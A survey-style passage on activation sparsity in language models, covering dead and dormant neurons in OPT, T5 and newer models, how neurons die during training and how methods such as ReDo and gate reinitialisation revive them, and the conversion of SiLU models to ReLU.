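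The accounts based on noise and on flatness overlap even more. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the matrix that noise would shrink in their account is also the main component of the loss's curvature. The two accounts differ on whether noise is necessary. In diagonal linear networks, gradient descent without batch noise does not generally reach the sparsest solution, even with large steps. But Liang and colleagues obtained rarely active neurons without any batch noise, so it is not necessary in every network.

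Researchers disagree most sharply about whether training reduces neurons' activations or the slopes of their activation functions. Experiments with ReLU cannot distinguish the two, because its output and slope are zero for the same inputs. Szatkowski and colleagues note that effective sparsity also appears with the smooth functions used in most current language models, without any constraint that would force it. But these functions do not settle the question either, since SiLU's output and slope, for example, both approach zero for very negative inputs. The best evidence so far comes from the shifted functions, and it favours the view that training reduces slopes.

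### Whether sparse networks are easier to learn

Sparsity might also persist because it is useful. In *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations*, Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) asked how much easier a network is to learn if no input activates more than k of its s hidden neurons. Their networks have one hidden layer, and each input consists of n values, each either 1 or −1.

As in T5, different inputs can need different neurons. Suppose the input is a short address and a list of bits, and the task is to output the bit at that address. A network can do this with one neuron per address. Each input activates at most one neuron, but deleting any neuron breaks the function for its address.

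Suppose a layer has s neurons and n inputs, and at most k neurons are active at once. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of training examples needed to learn the network grows at most in proportion to k × s × n. Without the limit on activity, it grows at least as fast as s². The proof therefore guarantees a saving when s is much larger than k × n. T5-Base is far from meeting this condition. About 83 neurons are active on average, so k × n is about 64,000, some twenty times the number of neurons in a layer.

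The savings in computing time are larger in theory, but depend on the data. If every combination of inputs is equally likely and k is small, the time grows only a little faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, even networks with one active neuron per input can be intractable to learn on arbitrary data. The fast method is a form of polynomial regression and does not train a neural network, so it does not explain why gradient descent would arrive at a sparse one.

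## Dead neurons and token detectors in the OPT models

The OPT models have many dead neurons. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated across over 20 million tokens of text. By contrast, Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the first encoder layer of T5-Base.

Voita and colleagues counted dead neurons in the OPT models, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They loaded one layer at a time, so even the largest model needed only one GPU. They found dead neurons only in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons were active on fewer tokens. Live neurons were least active in the layers with the most dead neurons, so they did not make up for the dead ones by firing more often.

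### What "never active" proves

A neuron's silence in a sample limits how often it can be active. Suppose a neuron is active on a fraction p of all tokens, and treat tokens as independent draws. The chance that it stays silent through N tokens is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ

This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3. For N = 20 million, that means p is about 1.5 in 10 million, so a neuron that was never active in the OPT sample is very probably active less often than that. The table gives the chance that a neuron looks dead for several rates and sample sizes.

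| Neuron is active once in | 8,192 tokens | 409,600 tokens | 1 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 92% | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 million tokens | 99% | 66% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10 million tokens | over 99% | 96% | 90% | 14% |
| 100 million tokens | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 82% |

Many of the neurons that *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* counts as dead over a million tokens could therefore be neurons that activate only rarely. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active units out of many. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls counts of dead units from a single batch noisy for this reason, and uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens instead.

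A whole layer gives stronger evidence than a single neuron. If every neuron in a layer were active once in 10 million tokens on average, about 14% of them would be silent in the OPT sample by chance. For 70% to be silent, at least 65% of the layer's neurons must be active less than once in 10 million tokens.

Real tokens are not independent, which weakens these limits. A rare name may appear ten times in the only document that mentions it. If a neuron activates in bursts of ten, the limit of 1.5 in 10 million applies to bursts, and the limit on activations rises to 1.5 in a million. A neuron that activates very rarely could still have a real function. OPT's training data had about 180 billion tokens, so a neuron active on 1.5 in 10 million of them would have been active about 27,000 times.

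Removing silent neurons is a more direct test of whether they matter. Wild and Anderson (2024) did this with a six-layer language model in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*. After 50,000 of a million training steps, they identified every neuron that was silent on one batch of 8,192 tokens and held it at zero for the rest of training. This removed about 30% of the model's neurons but made no statistical difference to its accuracy. When they removed the same share at random, performance collapsed. So one small batch was enough to identify neurons that this model could do without, although overall accuracy might not reveal the loss of a neuron that helps with a few rare words.

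### The contrast with T5

The difference in sample size cannot explain why OPT has dead neurons and T5's first layer has none. The OPT sample was about 50 times larger, so each neuron had far more chances to activate. On a sample as small as T5's, even more of OPT's neurons would have looked dead.

Model size is not a sufficient explanation either. T5-Base is much smaller than OPT-66B, but Voita and colleagues identify only the 350-million-parameter OPT model as having no dead neurons, so the 125-million-parameter OPT model, which is smaller than T5-Base, apparently has some.

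Two models trained on C4 differed greatly in how many first-layer neurons they used, so training text is not the only factor, though OPT's more varied text might matter too. In Wild and Anderson's model, only 13.3% of the 32,768 first-layer neurons were active on any token in a batch of 8,192. The same test on T5's first encoder layer would have found about 99% of neurons active, because that share was active on more than 1% of tokens.

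Unlike T5, both OPT and Wild and Anderson's model use only a decoder and predict the next token. The models also differ in learning rate, width and other details, and none of these experiments changes one factor at a time while keeping the rest at T5's settings. Separate experiments examine how training kills neurons.

### Neurons reserved for words

Voita and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the number of features a layer has to represent with its number of neurons. Early layers mostly represent shallow features, such as particular words, and these are few enough that a wide layer can reserve a neuron for each. Later layers represent finer shades of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so each neuron has to represent several and none is left unused. A larger model has more neurons for the same words, which would explain why it is sparser.

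If this is right, many live neurons in the early layers should respond to just a few tokens. Voita and colleagues looked for such token detectors with a test in three steps:

1. Between one and five tokens must account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. Of these tokens, keep only those on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the time.
3. The tokens that remain must still account for at least 95% of its activations.

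A hypothetical neuron is active 1,000 times: on 490 of 500 occurrences of "weather", 392 of 400 occurrences of "Weather", 100 of 200 occurrences of "climate", and 18 occurrences of other tokens. It passes the first step because three tokens cover 982 of its activations. The second step removes "climate" because the neuron is active on only half of that token's occurrences. The other two tokens cover 88% of the activations, so the neuron fails. Without its response to "climate", it would pass with 98%. The test thus excludes neurons that respond to a word only in certain contexts.

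OPT-66B has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Models with at least 13 billion parameters have many detectors in the first layer, while in smaller models the number rises over the early layers and then falls. Each layer of OPT-66B has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers do not. A similar test for three-token sequences found a sharp jump in the number covered at 30 billion parameters.

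These results support the idea of reserved neurons, but detectors are rare. OPT-66B has 64 MLP layers of 36,864 neurons each, so only about 0.2% of its neurons pass the test. In its sparsest layers, dead neurons outnumber detectors many times over.

Token detectors also occur in GPT-2, which uses GELU instead of OPT's ReLU. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random initial weights. Using 100 million tokens, they found that 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in every copy. The most common family of these neurons responded to single tokens. Neurons in this family were mostly in the first two layers, and several often responded to the same token in nearly the same way. One would expect such duplication if early layers have more neurons than they need.

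### Pushing against the current token

Voita and colleagues interpreted what a detector adds to the residual stream by taking the dot product of its output vector with the vector the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary. The neuron raises a token's score as a candidate for the next token if the product is positive and lowers the score if it is negative.

One neuron that detects "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and lowered the score of "weather" itself. Another that detects "school" raised "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowered "school". Over 80% of the token detectors had output vectors that pointed away from the tokens that triggered them.

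This makes sense because the residual stream represents the current token at the bottom of the model and has to represent a prediction of the next one at the top. Researchers had generally assumed that information about the current token is obscured by later additions. Voita and colleagues argue that the model also removes it explicitly, and believed this to be the first known example of such a mechanism. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that Elhage and colleagues had already suggested in a 2022 footnote that neurons might delete information, but had not followed it up.

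There are two reasons for caution. The dot products measure only a neuron's direct effect on the output, but the examples from OPT-66B come from the first layers of a very deep model, and dozens of later layers can change the result. Also, Voita and colleagues inferred the effect from the weights, and confirming it would require switching detectors off and seeing how the predictions change.

The pattern may also not be typical of early layers. Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes in 12 gated models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In the early layers of all 12, the median neuron wrote in roughly the direction it read, which reinforces what is already there. Neurons that write against what they read became more common towards the final layers. This is compatible with the OPT result, because the 0.2% of neurons that detect tokens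 would barely affect a layer's median. But it would be a mistake to describe early MLP layers as mainly deleting the current word.

### Neurons that respond to position

While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that were active only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. They then searched for neurons whose activity depends on position, using passages of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and program code. Let fₚ be how often a neuron is active at position p, and f its average over all T positions. The mutual information between activity and position is

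I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

The score is zero for a neuron that is equally active at every position. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always on in the first half of a passage and always off in the second scores 0.69, the maximum. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05. This threshold is fairly low, since a neuron active on two thirds of tokens in the first half and one third in the second would score 0.057, so they separated strong patterns from weak ones.

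The small models have the clearest examples of positional neurons. Ten neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model switch on and off at regular intervals along the passage, each slightly offset from the next, and together they cover every position. These oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models have none, and their positional neurons follow looser patterns. Some, for example, are inactive beyond a certain position.

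OPT's input includes a separate vector for each position, so it is unsurprising that some neurons respond to position. Voita and colleagues also trained a 125-million-parameter model without these vectors, and it still developed strong positional neurons, though not oscillating ones. Even in the ordinary version, the oscillating neurons appeared only between 150,000 and 300,000 training batches.

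Positional neurons fit poorly with Geva and colleagues' view of the MLP layer as a memory for patterns in text. The key of a strongly positional neuron matches a position in the passage regardless of the text, and its output vector does not seem to favour any meaningful set of next tokens.

### Dead neurons in other models

Newer models have dead neurons too, but far fewer by most counts. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined the first, middle and last layers of several models on questions, film reviews and online comments. They counted a ReLU neuron as dead if it was always zero, and any other neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. These are their figures for the unquantised models, meaning those with weights at full precision:

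| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The dead neurons in the OPT row are mostly where Voita and colleagues found them. The row also includes a few in the last layer, where they found none, possibly because it is based on a narrower choice of text. Phi-2 has dead neurons even though it does not use ReLU.

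Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU accounts for the near-absence of dead neurons in the last three rows. But part of the difference may come from the cut-off. GELU's output is within 0.1 of zero for any pre-activation below about −1.5, while SiLU's is within 0.1 only below about −3.5. A neuron whose pre-activation was always −3 would count as dead in Phi-2 and as alive in Llama. The SiLU models also have gated MLPs, so the table cannot separate the effect of the activation function from that of the gate.

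Gated models can have dead neurons. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model with a gated GELU layer. They used a different and stricter definition, counting a neuron as dead only if it has very low activity and also receives very small updates when training continues. About 5,630 of the model's 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead by this definition, and in each layer after the tenth the share was under 0.1%. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model whose first layer is an ordinary MLP, about 28.6% of that layer's 8,192 neurons were dead.

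Dewulf and colleagues repeated the counts on web pages, program code and mathematics, and almost exactly the same neurons were dead each time. This is some evidence against the idea that dead neurons simply respond to rare input. If many of them responded to specialised subjects, some that were inactive on web pages should have become active on code. The researchers call the check preliminary because it is hard to tell a dead neuron from a stable one in a finished model.

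Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, found few permanently inactive neurons in BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model. They gave it factual prompts in ten languages and looked at the last token of each, counting a neuron as inactive if its value was zero or negative. Of the neurons that were inactive on one prompt in all ten languages, fewer than 10% stayed inactive across the whole set of prompts. Checking only one token per prompt should make it easier to mistake a working neuron for a dead one, so the low figure suggests that few neurons are dead.

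### Problems with the explanation from words

The 350-million-parameter OPT model is the most obvious problem for the idea that early layers use some neurons to detect words and have others left over. It has the same vocabulary as the other OPT models, but it has no dead neurons, and its early neurons do not specialise in a few tokens as theirs do. Voita and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream's vector, which this model applies after each attention and MLP block instead of before. One model is too few to confirm the cause, but having a countable set of patterns to detect, such as words, is evidently not enough to produce dead neurons.

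The explanation is also hard to test with counts of dead neurons alone, because neurons with no function and neurons with a very narrow one both count in its favour. Voita and colleagues argue that if some of these neurons turn out to respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, this would further support their view, since the model would have neurons dedicated to even more specific things.

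A surplus of neurons also does not explain why training leaves some idle, since a model could use the spare neurons to represent its words more precisely or for something else. An experiment by Wild and Anderson bears on this, although they designed it to test how much capacity each layer can use. They trained a six-layer model in which 7,455 of the first layer's 32,768 neurons were active in a batch, and then trained a new model with only as many neurons in each layer as the first model had used there. The new model's first layer used only 1,364 neurons, or 18%, compared with 23% before, and the model performed substantially worse. If the original layer had needed about 7,455 neurons for its patterns, the new one should have used nearly all of its neurons. The share of idle neurons seems to depend more on how the layer trains than on how many patterns it has to store.

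Their first layer also differs from OPT's in that the neurons still in use were active often. The median one was active on 13.5% of the tokens in sequences where it activated at all, compared with 0.5% to 1.7% in the other layers. A neuron that responds to only one word would be active far less often.

Dewulf and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on the optimiser rather than on words. Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2 were both trained with Muon, a recent optimiser that can give some neurons persistently small updates. Correcting this eliminated dead neurons in the models they trained themselves. OPT is older than Muon, so its dead neurons must have another cause.

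Dead neurons can also occur far from the input. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that every neuron in the last block of ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, was dead, meaning that its activation never reached 0.01 on the test images. Other vision transformers in the comparison had about 5% to 7% dead neurons in the layer examined, and convolutional networks had none. A shortage of patterns to represent is unlikely to explain dead neurons in the final block of an image classifier.

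## How neurons die during training and how they are revived

Whatever first silences a ReLU neuron, its own gradient cannot bring it back. Take a neuron in an ungated layer with key k and output vector v, and let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. On one token, the gradients for the neuron's two weight vectors are

∂loss/∂k = (e · v) ReLU′(k · x) x

∂loss/∂v = ReLU(k · x) e

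When k · x is negative, ReLU's slope and output are both zero, so the neuron's input and output weights get no gradient from that token. A neuron that is off on most tokens still learns from the rest, but if it is off on every token, the task loss cannot update its weights. The same is true of all three of a neuron's weight vectors in a gated ReLU layer.

Researchers call the death of ReLU neurons during training the dying ReLU problem. Lu, Shin and colleagues studied its most extreme form, in which a whole network outputs the same value for every input, in *Dying ReLU and Initialization* (2019). They trained networks with ten layers of two neurons each to compute |x|, which two ReLU neurons can represent exactly. More than 90% of 1,000 runs collapsed to a constant.

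Many such networks are dead before training starts. If the random weights are symmetric around zero, each neuron in a layer has at least an even chance of being active on a given non-zero input, up to ties. Lu and colleagues proved that a network with L layers of N neurons is "born dead" with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᴸ⁻¹

The probability that a randomly initialized ten-layer ReLU network is dead from the start, giving the same output for every input, is at most about 70% with three neurons per layer and under 1% with ten. "Dying ReLU and Initialization" proposed giving each neuron one positive weight or bias at the start, which lowers this limit. A transformer's MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so the limit is practically zero even without this change, but the death of individual neurons during training still needs explaining.

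### What can still move a dead neuron

Changes in earlier layers can revive a dead neuron by changing its inputs. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, call a neuron tentatively dead if this could happen and permanently dead if it could not. In a plain network, the first hidden layer receives the raw data, which training does not change, so dead neurons there stay dead. In later layers, a neuron is permanently dead if its weights and bias are all zero or negative, because the ReLU outputs it receives are never negative.

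Neither case fits a transformer well. As Wild and Anderson point out, even the first MLP layer sits above an embedding layer and an attention layer, and training changes both. Its inputs also include negative numbers. In principle, any neuron with no bias and a non-zero key k would become active again on an input that points along k. But the task loss does not steer the earlier layers towards producing such an input, because a dead neuron does not affect the loss.

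Momentum can also move a dead neuron. Many optimisers follow a running average m of past gradients instead of the latest gradient g:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then weights ← weights − ηm

With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, the weights keep moving after the gradient falls to zero, by a total of nine times the last step. A neuron that has just died can therefore move much further into the region where it gets no gradient.

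Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, analysed how a single neuron with weights w and bias b dies. If its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, it is active with probability Φ(b/‖w‖). When b is −4‖w‖, it is active for only about three inputs in 100,000, and its gradient is almost zero. Momentum makes the weights oscillate as they approach the solution, and they can end up in this region of near-zero gradient. On four regression datasets, shrinking the target values killed more neurons, but only when the optimiser used momentum.

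Weight decay shrinks the weights of dead and live neurons alike. If a neuron has no bias, this scales all its pre-activations by the same positive factor, so negative pre-activations can't become positive. A penalty that rotates the weights is more likely to revive dead neurons. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a penalty that keeps the weight vectors in a layer close to perpendicular. When the weight vectors of live neurons move, the penalty also rotates those of dead neurons, which can revive some of them but isn't guaranteed to.

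### Smooth functions and small updates

SiLU and GELU have a non-zero slope at almost every negative pre-activation, so their neurons keep getting some gradient, though the amount depends on the function. At a pre-activation of −3, SiLU's slope is about −0.088 and GELU's is about −0.012. At −6, SiLU's is about −0.012, while GELU's is below one ten-millionth in size. A GELU neuron whose pre-activations stay at or below −6 is effectively dead.

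Both functions have a negative slope to the left of the dip in their curves. If a neuron's pre-activation is in that region and a higher activation would reduce the loss, gradient descent lowers the pre-activation, which brings the output closer to zero from below. A smooth function keeps the neuron trainable, but gradient descent may still move its pre-activation away from the positive side.

Neurons with smooth activation functions can also die because of the optimiser. Dewulf and colleagues traced how this happens with Muon, which replaces the running average of each weight matrix's gradients, M = UΣVᵀ, with UVᵀ. This makes the update equally strong in every direction of the matrix as a whole, but its rows can still differ in length, and each row of an MLP's input matrices belongs to one neuron. If a neuron's row in M has length ε, its row in the update has a length of at most ε divided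 by the smallest singular value of M. A neuron with a very small gradient therefore gets a very small update, so it learns little and its gradient tends to stay small.

In the models trained with Muon, the neurons split into a group with ordinary updates and a group with updates near zero, and the split changed little after the early part of training. Giving every row of the update matrix the same length eliminated the near-zero group. Aurora, an optimiser that does this, raised a 1.1-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 56.0% to 57.2%. Almost the whole gain came from one benchmark, MMLU, where the score rose from 29.7% to 38.8%. Aurora also changes how the live neurons learn, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the rescued neurons.

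### When neurons switch off in a small transformer

Wild and Anderson also recorded when neurons died in their six-layer model. They compared the first training batch with the end of training, again counting a neuron as on if any token in a batch activated it.

| Layer | On in first batch | Switched on later | Switched off later | On at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 13.2% |
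| Second | 93.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 79.3% |
| Third | 90.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 71.0% |
| Fourth | 89.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 73.1% |
| Fifth | 88.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 86.1% |
| Sixth | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 95.6% |

The first layer lost most of its neurons, while the last layer gained more than it lost. Most of the neurons in the last layer that were inactive at the start became active later, so inactivity early in training is often temporary. Wild and Anderson suggest that later layers may revive more neurons because more of the network below them is changing, or because their features require more neurons.

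Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps. The number then rose sharply, especially in the first layer, and levelled off by about step 50,000. Wild and Anderson conclude that the dynamics of training drive neuron death, as the model settles on a particular set of features. They take this timing as evidence against the usual explanation, that an unusual batch occasionally produces a large gradient that pushes a neuron below zero on every input. Such accidents should happen at a steady rate, or most often when the learning rate is highest, which they place within the first 8,000 steps.

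The timing is weaker evidence than they suggest. The learning rate rose until step 5,000 and then fell along a cosine curve. If that curve spans the full million steps, the learning rate was still above 99% of its peak at step 50,000, so the quiet period was mostly warm-up and most of the neurons died while the learning rate was near its peak.

Their comparison of peak learning rates also complicates the argument. The share of first-layer neurons in use at the end of training fell from 37.4% at a peak of 0.001 to 24.8% at 0.002 and 13.3% at 0.003, then rose to 19.9% at 0.005. In the third layer, the share rose with every increase in the peak rate, from 55.8% to 76.4%. Large steps evidently contribute to the losses in the first layer, but they do not reduce the share of neurons in use in every layer.

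The surviving neurons provide better evidence for Wild and Anderson's view. As neurons in the first layer died, the remaining ones became active on a growing share of tokens. Random accidents would not obviously produce that change.

### Moving targets in reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, researchers have isolated one cause of neuron death, a training target that shifts as the network learns. An agent that learns by trial and error often trains a network to predict future reward, and the target shifts because it includes the network's own current prediction.

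Sokar and colleagues measured dormancy with a score that compares a neuron's average activity with that of its layer. They write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but their formula makes the scores average 1, and 0.1 is a low threshold only if the scores average 1. With the threshold τ set to 0, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily in agents learning to play Atari games.

To find out why neurons go dormant in reinforcement learning, researchers first trained a network to classify photographs. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell during training. When they reshuffled the labels periodically, the number rose, jumping at each reshuffle. They then trained an agent on a fixed set of recorded games, so that its inputs no longer depended on its own play. Dormant neurons still accumulated, but the number fell when the researchers fixed the targets as well. Moving targets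 thus appear to matter much more than changing inputs.

More training on each piece of experience produced more dormant neurons. Reducing the learning rate to a quarter lowered the share of dormant neurons, but it remained high. Networks two or four times as wide had a similar share, and replacing ReLU with another activation function lowered it only slightly. Most neurons that became dormant stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agent's scores.

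Sokar and colleagues trained a network that already had many dormant neurons to imitate a stronger agent. Its performance got worse over time, while a network that started from random weights kept improving. This fits the idea that dormant neurons reduce a network's capacity to learn, though the two networks also differed in all their other weights.

Their remedy, ReDo, checks every layer at regular intervals and recycles the dormant neurons in two steps:

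1. Draw new incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training.
2. Set the outgoing weights to zero.

The second step prevents the new neuron from disturbing what the network has learned. If τ is 0, the reset leaves the network's output unchanged. The neuron can still learn, because it is now active on some inputs and its outgoing weights get a gradient. Once the outgoing weights are no longer zero, its incoming weights get a gradient too.

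On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the performance collapse that otherwise came with more frequent training updates. It did better than weight decay or resetting a whole layer. Recycling the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones, caused performance to collapse. A threshold of 0.1 worked better than 0, which suggests that weakly active neurons were worth recycling too. ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant neurons but did not eliminate them.

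### Dormant neurons in language models

The main cause of dormant neurons that Sokar and colleagues identified, changing training targets, is absent from ordinary language model training, where the next token in a given text stays the same throughout. Judging by their experiment with fixed labels, language models should therefore have few dormant neurons, but OPT has many dead ones, so changing targets cannot be the only cause. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Most experiments on loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things, change the task abruptly, and the problem is smaller when the change is gradual.

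Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-style models with GELU, from 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters, on eight languages in turn. They trained on each language for 5 billion tokens, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

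All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, though this happened later in the larger ones. In two of the three models that the researchers examine most closely, dormant neurons also accumulated, mostly in one layer. With a threshold of 0.01, more than 95% of the neurons were dormant in the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model, and nearly 80% in the tenth layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But dormant neurons cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity, because in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity of the three, the share of dormant neurons did not rise after the fifth cycle, while learning continued to get worse.

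The 95% figure is hard to interpret because each neuron's score is relative to the layer's mean. If 95% of a layer's neurons score at most 0.01, the other 5% must average about 20 for the mean score to be 1. This could happen because most neurons became quiet or because a few became extremely active. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured activity only on Vietnamese text, so a neuron that responds mainly to Russian or Japanese could count as dormant.

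Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even without abrupt switches between languages, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight, though the 27-million-parameter model took longer. The dormancy figures above come from the models that switched languages, so they do not show whether training on a constant mixture has the same effect on neurons. *SingularClip* (2026) treats dormant neurons as one of several mechanisms of plasticity loss, alongside out-of-date optimiser averages and a shrinking effective learning rate. The evidence from language models fits this view better than the view that dormancy is the main cause.

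### Reviving neurons under an activation penalty

A penalty on activations can kill neurons even when the data and targets are stable. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues trained gated ReLU models with an L1 penalty. While a gate is open, the penalty pushes its value towards zero, and the push does not weaken as the value shrinks. Once the gate is closed on every token, neither the penalty nor the task loss changes the neuron's weights.

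In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, at the recommended penalty, the share of neurons that were inactive for a whole training step settled at over 30% within about the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. Stronger penalties killed more neurons.

Because the neurons died so early, Cetin and colleagues tried delaying the penalty. The model trained for 5,000 steps without it, and the penalty then rose to its full strength over the next 5,000. As an alternative, they kept the penalty on from the start and partly reinitialised the gate weights of dead neurons after every step:

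new gate weights = 0.9 × old gate weights + 0.1 × random noise

The noise has the same spread as the model's initial weights. If a neuron stays dead, the influence of its old gate weights halves about every seven steps. Unlike ReDo, this method leaves the outgoing weights unchanged, so a revived neuron affects the output immediately.

| Training method | Penalty strength | Active neurons per token, of 5,632 | Test loss | Mean accuracy on seven tasks |
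|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| Standard penalty | 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| Penalty with reinitialised gates | 0.00002 | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| Delayed penalty | 0.0003 | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

Both methods prevented nearly all neuron death, but only reinitialising kept the model equally sparse. With the delayed penalty, the number of active neurons grew during training and ended at 108, even though the penalty was 15 times as strong. Raising the penalty further made training unstable. The neurons may have stayed active because, by the time the penalty began, they were already useful enough for the task loss to keep them on. However, the two methods used different penalty strengths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the delay.

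Accuracy was higher with reinitialised gates, 46.6% against 46.2%, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because it comes from one run of each kind and the test loss did not improve. It is clearer that reviving nearly a third of the neurons made little difference. In the standard model, 30% of neurons were dead and the live ones were active on about 0.7% of tokens on average. After the revival, the same amount of activity was spread over almost all neurons, at about 0.5% each. The extra neurons may not help a model of this size trained on 30 billion tokens. Cetin and colleagues suggest that they could matter more under stronger penalties, where accuracy starts to fall.

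Reinitialising after every step could also erase what neurons have learned about rare inputs, and average accuracy would be unlikely to reveal the loss. A neuron that responds to something found once in ten million tokens would be silent in about 90% of steps, and the method would overwrite its gate weights along with those of the dead neurons.

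## Replacing smooth activation functions with ReLU

By 2023 most large language models no longer used ReLU. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama used SiLU in their gates, while the open models MPT and Falcon used GELU. According to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), smooth functions replaced ReLU because they made training more stable and improved results on downstream tasks. In Shazeer's comparison, the gate had mattered much more than the choice of activation function, but designers adopted gates and smooth functions together and lost the exact zeros that ReLU produces.

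*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Apple, compared activation sparsity in models that use ReLU and models that use smooth activation functions. In OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, 97% of the activations that reach an MLP layer's output matrix are zero. The figure is 1% for Falcon 7B and 0% for Llama 7B, which use smooth functions. The paper argued that smooth functions bring little or no benefit to make up for this loss of sparsity, and that designers should go back to ReLU.

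### From SiLU to ReLU by degrees

To test this, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. The models differed only in the activation function, which came from a single family:

f(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

The function z·σ(βz), where z is the pre-activation and σ is the sigmoid, is SiLU when β = 1, closely approximates GELU when β = 1.7, and approaches ReLU as β grows. "ReLU Strikes Back" trained one model with each of these three activation functions and a fourth with β = 8, which lies between GELU and ReLU.

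The formula can also be written as SiLU(βz)/β, so raising β shrinks the curve towards the origin. SiLU's minimum of −0.28 becomes −0.035 at β = 8. For a pre-activation of −1, the output is −0.27 with SiLU, −0.15 at β = 1.7, −0.0003 at β = 8 and exactly 0 with ReLU. Because no finite β gives exact zeros, sparsity in the first three models can be measured only by counting very small outputs as inactive.

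All four models reached similar accuracy, while sparsity rose with β. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that GELU or SiLU sometimes performed slightly better, but argued that ReLU could catch up with slightly longer training. Their test was considerably larger than earlier comparisons, which had used models of at most a few hundred million parameters and no more than 35 billion tokens. However, it tested only the shape of the activation function, because OPT's MLP layers have no gate.

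The activation function changed what the models learned. The distributions of their pre-activations were the same at the start and gradually diverged. The closer the function was to ReLU, the more tightly the pre-activations gathered around zero.

### Relufication in two stages

Retraining every existing model with ReLU would be far too expensive, so Mirzadeh and colleagues also converted finished ones, a process they call relufication. It has two stages:

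1. Replace the activation function in the MLP layers with ReLU, then fine-tune the model on 30 billion tokens.
2. Insert additional ReLUs after the normalisation layers, which feed the attention and MLP layers, and fine-tune on 50 billion tokens.

OPT already has ReLU in its MLP layers, so only the second stage applies to it. The accuracy column shows average accuracy over nine tasks, with no examples in the prompt.

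| Model | MLP activations at zero | Billion operations per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 6.6 | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 94% | 4.1 | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 95% | 2.2 | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 6.6 | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 62% | 4.8 | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 65% | 2.9 | 66.4% |
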